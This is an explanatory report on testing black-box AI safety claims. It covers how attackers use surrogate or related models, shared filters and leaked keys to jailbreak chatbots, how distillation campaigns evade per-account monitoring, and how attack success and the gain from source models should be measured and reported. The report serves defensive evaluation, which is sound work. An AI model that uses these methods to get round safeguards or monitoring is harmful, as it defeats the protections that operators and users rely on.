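Attacks from defended surrogates did two to three times as much damage to defended targets as attacks from undefended surrogates. Fenaux and colleagues found that using a defended surrogate helped even when its defence wasn't identical to the target's. Still, the attacks did much less damage to defended targets than to undefended classifiers, and the averages don't show which pairs of defences have the least in common.

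Variety also has a drawback for a company with many products. If ten products share a filter that misses 5% of harmful messages, a given harmful message has a 5% chance of passing in all ten and otherwise passes in none. If the products use independent filters that each miss 5%, the message has about a 40% chance of passing in at least one. Separate filters help protect a particular product from what attackers learn elsewhere, but they also help someone who will accept harmful output from any product.

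### Looking for probing across accounts and companies

Attackers can stay under per-account query limits by using many accounts. In February 2026, Anthropic accused three Chinese companies of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to conduct more than 16 million exchanges with Claude for distillation, an average of less than 700 per account. It attributed over 13 million exchanges to MiniMax, over 3.4 million to Moonshot and over 150,000 to DeepSeek.

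The accounts Anthropic describes were recognizable as a group because they shared payment methods, sent requests at coordinated times and repeated near-identical prompts aimed at one skill. One reselling service ran more than 20,000 accounts at once and mixed distillation requests with those of ordinary customers. Reselling services also reached Claude through other companies' cloud platforms, so Anthropic shares technical signs of the campaigns with cloud providers and other AI developers.

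Anthropic says it has "high confidence" in its attributions, but its post includes neither the underlying records nor replies from the three companies. DeepSeek had rebutted earlier allegations that it used American models' outputs to train R1. The number of exchanges doesn't show how much the companies gained. Interconnects, a newsletter on AI research, judged the impact of the three operations "very mixed", though it said distillation can bring large gains in skills for which a lab lacks its own training methods.

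Detecting these campaigns didn't prevent later ones. Lawfare reports that Anthropic told US lawmakers that operators affiliated with Alibaba had used more than 25,000 accounts for 28.8 million exchanges between 22 April and 5 June. That averages about 26 exchanges a day per account, which would be normal for a programmer. Javaheri and colleagues think providers' checks on groups of requests have mostly worked after the fact, and call for checks that can stop a campaign while it is running.

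In October Anthropic reported that, by its own measurement, new safeguards had reduced the data harvested in distillation attacks by 90–99% (The Straits Times, *New safeguards sharply reduce AI distillation attacks*). The Tribune's *Anthropic strengthens defences against distillation attacks against Claude* lists the measures, which include controls on moving reasoning between accounts, a two-stage classifier that blocks extraction attempts, and bans, usage caps and charges for blocked queries. Anthropic also accused the Chinese company Z.ai of trying to distil Claude while developing its GLM-5.3 model. Z.ai did not immediately respond to Reuters's request for comment.

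The 90–99% figure refers to reasoning tokens, so competitors may still be collecting as many answers and summaries as before, which are all that the reconstruction methods need. Anthropic also can't count extraction that it fails to detect. Because it introduced several measures together, it's unclear how much of the drop came from the monitoring.

Anthropic says that it turned away significant revenue and that its false-positive rate is below 0.1%. Neither news report explains what the rate is a percentage of. If it is a percentage of legitimate requests, the system could wrongly block up to 1,000 in every million. Customers may also object to the surveillance. Shen (2026) mentions in *Zhipu AI’s new tool turns GLM-5.2 into agent amid Anthropic rivalry* that Anthropic had to answer a claim in July that it covertly tracked Chinese users.

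Monitoring is difficult when two companies use the same guardrail, because neither sees all of an attacker's queries. If the supplier runs the guardrail on its own servers, it can examine both companies' traffic together. If each company runs its own copy, combining the traffic requires sharing logs that contain customers' messages. If the attacker works on a downloaded model, there are no logs to examine.

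### Deciding what to disclose

Fenaux and colleagues measured how much an attacker gains from learning only whether the target has a defence. They treated the attack as a game in which the defender chooses a defended or undefended classifier and the attacker chooses a defended or undefended surrogate. They compared a version where neither knows the other's choice with one where the attacker knows the defender's choice before choosing. The value of the information is the difference in the target's error rate between the two versions.

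Knowing the defender's choice helped the attacker only slightly. For a fixed attack method, it raised the error rate by an average of 0.46 percentage points on CIFAR10 and 0.33 on ImageNet. When the attacker could also pick the best of the nine methods, the gain was zero on CIFAR10 and 0.18 points on ImageNet.

The average error rates help explain why. On CIFAR10, defended classifiers made fewer errors under attack whichever surrogate the attacker used (14.8% versus 77.4%, and 20.4% versus 25.3%). A sensible defender would therefore use a defence, and the attacker can assume so. On ImageNet the choice is less obvious, because defended classifiers did slightly worse than undefended ones against attacks from defended surrogates (32.3% versus 31.3%). The attacker has more reason to be unsure, so concealing the choice helps the defender a little.

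Fenaux and colleagues conclude that hiding whether a model has a defence can benefit its owner. The measured benefit is under half a point, though, and anyone attacking a commercial chatbot can assume it has some defence. Knowing *which* guardrail the chatbot uses would probably help an attacker much more, but the experiment didn't measure that, and an attacker may be able to identify the guardrail by querying the chatbot anyway.

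Secrecy also makes independent testing harder. Panfilov and colleagues had to infer from the APIs' behaviour how providers encrypted reasoning. Zhang and colleagues didn't know how OpenAI produces its summaries, so they trained their inversion model on imitations of them. Javaheri and colleagues had to rely on "the little publicly released information" to judge whether real attackers use methods like theirs. A researcher who follows a provider's terms of use may learn less about a defence than an attacker with thousands of fake accounts.

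A company can keep its keys and thresholds private while describing its method and test results. Customers would also benefit from knowing which guardrails and keys a product shares with other products. Attackers could use such a list to decide which products to probe, so the company might give it only to customers and evaluators who agree to keep it confidential.

### Which measure answers which route

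The four measures work differently on the three routes from one model to another:

| Measure | Shared secret or defence | Related weaknesses | Source that can decrypt the target's data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Less in each reply | Slows extraction if every model that shares the secret does it | Little effect on attacks developed on other models | Helps only if the source can't be made to write out the data |
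| Different defences | Separate keys remove a shared key; separate filters help if their mistakes differ | Little effect unless the models themselves also differ | Separate keys help only if the server won't use the target's key for the source |
| Monitoring across accounts | Can reveal long probing | Misses work on downloaded models | Can reveal data sent to the wrong model |
| Secrecy about the defence | Delays an attacker who has to identify it | Very small benefit in the image experiments | Little effect, since testing reveals which models can read the data |

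None of the four fully addresses related weaknesses. The direct remedy for the decryption route is still to bind each encrypted reasoning block to its context. Anthropic's *Preserved thinking* explains that the company's API now rejects a block by default if the customer has edited the messages before it. But on four of the six models the document lists, the rule exempts accounts created before 31 August 2026.

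## Testing a black-box security claim when other models can be queried

Fixing a weakness on one system doesn't fix it on every other system that has it. The replay attack on encrypted reasoning still worked through Microsoft's Azure cloud after the providers had blocked it on their own APIs, and an evaluator who tested only those APIs would have missed this. To test a black-box security claim properly, an evaluator should:

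1. State the claim and the secrets it rests on.
2. List every model an attacker can reach that might help, including old versions, services that run the same filter, and open-weight relatives (models with published weights and a common origin).
3. Record what each one shares with the target.
4. Attack the target alone, then with source models, then with white-box access.
5. Count the queries to all models, and separately count those the target's operator would see.
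6. Test again when any listed model changes.

Most of these steps extend existing advice on testing a single model.

### A claim that a test can contradict

No experiment can contradict the statement "our model is secure because attackers have only black-box access". Carlini and colleagues argue that every defence needs a threat model, which specifies the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge, partly so that a test could prove the defence's designers wrong. A company could instead claim that an attacker with 1,000 queries for each harmful request will get fewer than 15% of those requests fulfilled.

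This claim still doesn't specify whether the attacker may query other models. Carlini and colleagues consider an attack outside the stated threat model useful research, but not a break of the defence. A company could therefore dismiss any attack that used a source model. To prevent this, the claim should allow the attacker to use any available model and should count all the queries.

The company should also list the secrets the claim depends on, who holds each one, how quickly the holder can replace it, and which systems' replies depend on it. The owner must be able to replace each secret across all of those systems, and an attacker must not be able to extract it by querying any of them.

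The evaluator has to try to defeat the defence, because random testing is unlikely to find rare failures. In an example from Carlini and colleagues, a system fails once in a billion times, so a million random trials have less than a 0.1% chance of finding the failure, but an attacker looks for it deliberately. Standard attacks with default settings aren't enough either, because their designers tuned them to older defences.

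### Listing the other models

Using other models is a normal part of a black-box attack. *SoK: Robustness in Large Language Models against Jailbreak Attacks* (2026) defines a black-box attacker as someone who can only send inputs and observe replies, but who may also use surrogates. The evaluator can start with these candidates:

| Model within the attacker's reach | What it may share with the target | How to check |
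|---|---|---|
| Another product from the same company | Keys, filters, safety training, permission to decrypt | Company records |
| An old version of the target | Most of its weights and weaknesses | Release history |
| A copy of the target hosted by a partner | The whole model, perhaps with looser rules | Send both copies the same requests |
| Another company's product with the same filter | The filter and its default threshold | Ask the supplier, or compare borderline messages |
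| A public parent or sibling | Layers, tokenizer, training data | Licence notices and model cards |
| An unrelated model | Common weaknesses | Compare transfer with the target's base rate |

Fenaux and Kerschbaum sort what an attacker can know into information about the model, its data, its training and its defence. An evaluator could use these as headings for recording what each candidate shares with the target. The evaluator would have to add keys and permission to decrypt, which play no part in the image attacks they surveyed. Their scheme also allows partial knowledge, such as knowing that the target has one of several architectures, so an evaluator could likewise record "one of three filters". If nobody knows whether two models share something, the evaluator should test them as if they might.

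The list should also describe the attacker's access to each model. *SoK: Pitfalls in Evaluating Black-Box Attacks* reviews 164 black-box attacks on image classifiers and classifies them by whether the attacker can query the target before the final attempt, what the replies contain, and the amount and quality of data the attacker starts with. One of its examples is a model that runs on the attacker's own computer inside a secure enclave, a protected part of the processor that hides the weights. The attacker still has only black-box access, but nobody limits or logs the queries. If a filter also runs in an enclave on the attacker's computer, that copy may be the most useful source on the list.

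### Measuring the gain from a source

The gain from source models is the attack success rate with them minus the rate without them, when the attacker has the same total number of queries, Q:

gain(Q) = ASR with sources(Q) − ASR without sources(Q)

ASR is the attack success rate, here the share of goals that the attacker achieves. Suppose the target is a chatbot with a filter from an outside supplier, and the source is another company's chatbot with the same filter. The evaluator draws separate random sets of 200 goals from one large collection and allows an average of 1,000 queries per goal in each arm (version) of the experiment:

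| Arm | Queries to source, per goal | Queries to target, per goal | Goals achieved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Target alone | 0 | 1,000 | 12 of 200 (6%) |
| With the source | 900 | 100 | 46 of 200 (23%) |

The gain is 17 percentage points. Because the two arms are independent, the 95% confidence interval is

0.17 ± 1.96 · √(0.06 · 0.94/200 + 0.23 · 0.77/200)

or about 10 to 24 points. The company's claim of less than 15% looks correct if the attacker can query only the target, but it fails once the attacker can also query the source.

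A smaller test would be much less informative. If the attacker achieved 3 of 50 goals without the source and 11 of 50 with it, the gain would be 16 points, but the interval would run from about 3 to 29 points. The evaluator would need nearly 500 goals in each arm to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 6% to 11%.

The usual formula also fails for rates close to 0 or 1, so *Breaking the Assumptions* (2026), an audit of jailbreak defences, uses Wilson score intervals. If an attacker achieves none of 200 goals, the usual formula gives an interval from 0% to 0%, as though success were impossible, while Wilson's gives 0% to 1.9%. In the example above, the two methods give almost the same interval for the gain.

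#### A control source

The attacker might have improved just by practising on another chatbot. To check this, the evaluator adds an arm in which the attacker spends the same 900 queries per goal on a control source with an unrelated filter. Suppose this attacker achieves 14 of 200 goals (7%). Practice then accounts for about 1 percentage point of the gain (interval −4 to 6). The success rate is 16 points higher with the shared-filter source than with the control (interval 9 to 23), so the shared filter explains nearly all of the gain.

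This conclusion depends on the two sources being otherwise alike. They should return the same kind of reply and, as in transfer studies, have similar base rates of successful attacks. If the control runs a different language model as well as a different filter, the gain could come from the shared model. An evaluator who controls the source can run a cleaner test by changing only its filter. To test for a shared key, the evaluator can give the source a new key and see whether the gain disappears.

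#### Using the same goals in every arm

An evaluator can instead give every arm the same 200 goals. The totals of 12 and 46 are then not enough to calculate the interval, because it also depends on how many goals the attacker achieved in both arms. Suppose there were 10:

| | Achieved with the source | Not achieved with the source |
|---|---|---|
| Achieved without it | 10 | 2 |
| Not achieved without it | 36 | 152 |

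The gain is still (36 − 2)/200, or 17 points. If b is the number of goals achieved only with the source, c the number achieved only without it, and n the number of goals, the standard error is

√(b + c − (b − c)²/n) / n

This gives an interval of about 11 to 23 points, slightly narrower than before. If no goal had succeeded in both arms, the interval would be 10 to 24 again. Using the same goals in both arms therefore narrows the interval when goals that are easy in one arm tend to be easy in the other.

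McNemar's test, the usual significance test for paired results, excludes the 162 goals with the same outcome in both arms. The other 38 split 36 to 2. If the source made no difference, a split at least this uneven would occur less than once in 100 million experiments.

The attacker must not use in one arm of the test what it learned in another. An automated attacker can start each arm with its memory erased, but people remember what worked, so human testing needs a separate team for each arm.

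#### When one surrogate serves every goal

None of these intervals accounts for chance variation in how the attack is prepared. The attacker in the example might use all 180,000 source queries to build one surrogate of the filter and then use it for all 200 goals, so an unusually good or bad surrogate would affect every result. To measure this effect, the evaluator has to repeat the whole attack several times, with a new surrogate each time, and report how much the gain varies.

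Selecting the best of many sources can also make a useless source look helpful. If an evaluator tests 20 useless sources, each at the 5% significance level, there is a 64% chance that at least one will appear to make a difference. The evaluator should therefore choose the most promising source on one set of goals and measure its gain on another. The same goes for attack settings. *Single-Configuration Attack Success Rate Is Not Enough* (2026) recommends reporting how success varies across an attack's settings, because a high reported rate may describe only the best one.

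Testing with only one source model at a time can also miss attacks that need two, for instance if one reveals the filter's threshold and another reveals its rules. The evaluator should therefore include a test in which the attacker can use every listed model.

### Two ways to count queries

A source can be very useful to an attacker even if it doesn't raise the success rate for a fixed total number of queries. For example, if two chatbots share a filter but only one limits queries, the attacker can avoid the limit by sending queries to the other. The evaluator therefore also has to compare the arms at an equal number of queries to the target.

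In the hypothetical test, the attacker without a source sent the target ten times as many queries as the attacker with one. If limited to the same 100 queries per goal, the attacker without a source would presumably have had a success rate of at most 6%. The gain from having a source, at equal target queries, would then be between 17 and 23 percentage points.

*Fair ASR* (He, Wen and colleagues, 2026) compares jailbreaks by the number of queries they send to the target, and separately counts calls to any model that helps write the prompts. It counts target queries because every black-box attack has to make them, companies limit and monitor them, and an evaluator can count them exactly. It argues against measuring the whole attack by total compute, because attacks that use the same amount of compute can send very different numbers of queries to the target. A single total of queries across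 all models has the same drawback, so an evaluator should also report the number for each model.

He and colleagues tested 11 attacks on five models, with up to 100 target queries per request. The most successful, ReNeLLM, worked on 98.7% of requests and needed 3.9 target queries on average. But it can call its own model repeatedly to rewrite and check a prompt before sending anything to the target. The target's operator would see only about four queries in the logs and could greatly underestimate the attacker's effort.

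The ranking of attacks also depended on the number of target queries allowed. On a small Llama model, TAP, which uses another model to improve its prompts, succeeded on 60.5% of requests within five queries. Best-of-N, which tries random variations, succeeded on 43.5%. Within 100 queries, Best-of-N succeeded on 96.0% and TAP on 91.5%.

The gain from querying a source model probably depends on the total query budget. With very few queries in total, the attacker may learn nothing useful from the source and have fewer left for the target, so the gain could be negative. With a very large budget, the attacker may succeed on nearly every goal without a source, so a source can add little. An evaluator should report the gain at several budgets, because testing only one could miss the range in which a source helps most.

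If an attacker can download the source model, computing time is a better measure of effort than the number of queries, because nobody charges for or logs queries to a downloaded model. Suya and colleagues found that researchers usually compare transfer attacks after the same number of steps, even though some attacks take much less time per step. When Suya and colleagues gave the attacks equal time instead, some could run for more steps and achieved higher success rates.

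### Fair baselines and reliable judges

A weak attack in the target-alone arm makes any source look useful, so the evaluator should use the best methods available in that arm, including simple ones. One paper claimed to have beaten an earlier attack, but Suya and colleagues overturned the claim by giving the earlier attack surrogate models too. In He and colleagues' tests, CodeAttack, a set of eight fixed templates, succeeded on an average of 90.7% of requests, more than all but one of the automated attacks.

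Repeating a harmful request can be enough for an attack to succeed. In *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026) sent 50 undisguised harmful requests to Llama 2. With one answer per request, an AI judge counted no successes. In a separate experiment with 100 answers per request, it counted successes on half of the requests, though some of the answers were incoherent or unrelated to the request. If only the arm with a source model included this many repetitions, the evaluator might credit the source model with successes that came from repetition.

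An attack's measured success rate can depend more on the judge than on the attack itself. When Nguyen and colleagues translated harmful requests into languages such as Zulu, the success rate was 96.0% with a judge that looked only for refusal phrases and 2.7% with the AI judge. On one model, 31 of the 50 final answers only translated the request back into English.

Even when every arm uses the same judge, the comparison can be unfair if the arms produce different numbers of answers. Suppose the judge wrongly counts one harmless answer in 1,000 as a success, and the evaluator counts a goal as achieved if any answer passes. If the target-alone arm produces 1,000 target answers per goal, the judge's mistakes alone would give it a 63% success rate. If the arm that also uses the source produces only 100, mistakes alone would give it about 10%. This difference could hide a real gain from the source.

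It is therefore safest to have people check every apparent success. In *Breaking the Assumptions*, three people checked a sample of the judge's decisions and settled disagreements by majority vote. If the claim is only about a filter, an evaluator with access to the filter's logs can see directly which messages it allowed.

The evaluator also has to specify what the success rate is a percentage of. Nguyen and colleagues count goals, while *Breaking the Assumptions* counts conversations. An attacker who needs 50 conversations to achieve each goal has a success rate of 100% by the first measure and 2% by the second.

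### How much the attacker should know

Researchers disagree about how much knowledge to give the attacker in a test. Carlini and colleagues favour assuming full knowledge of the defence. They argue that a defence that withstands a white-box test will also withstand black-box attackers, whereas the reverse doesn't follow. *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025), a study of attacks on language-model defences, also assumes that the attacker knows the design and has ample computing power, so that the result reflects the strength of the defence and not the limits of one attacker. Results from such tests also stay valid for longer, because they don't depend on which details are secret today.

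The argument for testing against a more realistic attacker is that few attackers have the target's weights. Suya and colleagues consider black-box attacks a more practical threat to many deployed systems, and He and colleagues object to tests with unlimited queries because providers suspend accounts that send repeated attacks. If two filters both fail a white-box test, a company still needs to know whether an attacker without the weights could defeat one in an afternoon and the other only after months of work. White-box tests also require the company's cooperation, and companies often give outside evaluators only limited access.

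But a low success rate in a realistic test may just mean that nobody has developed a good attack yet. Suya and colleagues developed the best known attack for a setting in which a classifier returns scores for only its few most likely labels, but it did worse than existing attacks that use only the top label. An attacker who sees the scores can ignore them and use the label-only attack, so the true risk can't be lower than the risk from that attack. In any test, if attackers do worse when they know more, the evaluator hasn't found the best attack for the better-informed attacker.

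The two kinds of test measure different things, and an evaluator who runs both can estimate how much protection secrecy provides. Suppose a white-box attacker achieves 120 of 200 goals (60%) in the hypothetical test. Secrecy then lowers the success rate by 54 percentage points against an attacker who has no source, but by only 37 points against one who has the source with the same filter. Access to that one source has removed almost a third of the protection. A company that relied on the remaining 37 points would be assuming that no better source will appear.

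#### What a white-box test can leave out

White-box results give a conservative bound on how much source models can help an attacker only if the white-box attacker knows everything those models could reveal. Evaluators normally let the defender keep keys secret even in a white-box test, but a source model may leak a key or use it on the attacker's behalf. The replay attack, for example, exposed other customers' reasoning, which the strong model's weights alone would not have revealed.

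Evaluators should therefore also test an attacker who has the secret itself, or access to every system that can use it. This shows how much harm a leak would cause. If the attacker gains a great deal, the company has to show that none of the models on the list can leak the secret.

Even then, a white-box test does not prove an upper limit on attack success, because the attackers may have missed something. *The Attacker Moves Second* notes that human testers are still the most effective at tailoring attacks to a defence, but that testing with many people is expensive. An evaluator who runs only automated white-box attacks could therefore report a lower success rate than skilled people would achieve with black-box access.

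### What official guidance asks for

NIST's 2025 taxonomy recommends that anyone who proposes a defence should also try to break it. It describes white-box testing as a way to examine worst-case attackers, and black-box attacks as the most practical. It doesn't set a test that models must pass, and it deliberately leaves aside how organizations should decide whether to use a model.

NIST counts attacks transferred from another model among the black-box methods, so a black-box test without source models leaves out a recognized kind of attack. It also warns that attackers can use open-weight models to prepare attacks on closed ones, and that a filter may fail on the same inputs as the model it monitors. However, it doesn't recommend separately measuring how much source models help an attacker.

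The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) gives more detailed advice on procedure. AISI's *Principles for safeguard evaluation*, from February 2025, recommends five steps to developers:

1. State what the safeguards must prevent, which attackers they must stop and what the developer is assuming.
2. Describe the safeguards.
3. Collect evidence that they work, with help from outside testers or reviewers.
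4. Plan regular reassessments.
5. Decide whether the evidence and the plan are sufficient, and explain why.

Source models fit easily into these steps, though AISI's summary doesn't mention them. The developer can state in the first step which other models the attacker may use, and report in the third how much they helped. AISI's second step includes safeguards that keep attackers from getting access. If a developer relies on vetting the target's customers, the evaluator has to check whether someone who fails the vetting can still query a related model.

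AISI also introduces a template for developers in its *Principles for evaluating misuse safeguards of frontier AI systems*. In May 2025 it followed this with *Making safeguard evaluations actionable*, which gives an example of a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe enough to use. In the example, a developer estimates how much effort it takes to evade the safeguards. If a source model makes evasion easier, an estimate based only on attacks on the target would be too high.

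#### When to test again

NIST and AISI both advise developers to keep testing after release. NIST warns that an evaluation describes a model at one moment and may underestimate what attackers with more time, resources or luck can do. New attack methods can also make old results obsolete. In February 2026, AISI introduced an automated technique that generates universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. Evaluators could not have included this technique in a test the year before.

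Source models create further reasons to retest, because the risk to the target can change even when the target doesn't. A developer might publish the weights of a related model, a partner might loosen its limits, or a supplier might sell the same filter to a company that displays its scores. Someone has to watch for these changes, because annual tests won't catch them in time.

A retest doesn't always require every arm. The evaluator can first resend attacks that worked before and run the source arm for the model that changed. If the old attacks now fail, the evaluator still has to try new ones, because someone may have blocked only those particular attacks.

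### What to report

A success rate by itself doesn't allow readers to judge a claim or repeat the test. The report should contain at least the following, shown here with entries for the hypothetical chatbot:

| Item | Example entry |
|---|---|
| Claim | Success on fewer than 15% of goals, at 1,000 queries per goal over all models |
| Secrets | The filter's rules and threshold, who holds them and how long replacement takes |
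| Attacker's knowledge | Knows which filter the target uses, but not its threshold |
| Other models | Those tested, those listed but not tested, and what each shares with the target |
| Results | Target alone 12 of 200; control source 14; shared-filter source 46; white-box access 120 |
| Gain | 17 points (95% interval 10 to 24), separate goals in each arm |
| Queries per goal | 1,000 to the target alone, or 900 to a source and 100 to the target |
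| Repetition | Number of surrogates built, and how much the gain varied |
| Judge | Who or what decided on success, and the error rate in a human check |
| Cost to ordinary users | Share of harmless requests that the filter blocks |
| Retesting | Date of the test, and the changes that will trigger another |
| Conclusion | The claim fails if attackers can query the other chatbot |

The report should say how much the defense hinders ordinary users, because a filter that blocks everything would pass any attack test. For the same reason, NIST recommends evaluating robustness together with accuracy and other qualities. AISI's advice allows the company to leave confidential entries out of the public version, but the company should still publish how many related models it knows about and did not test.
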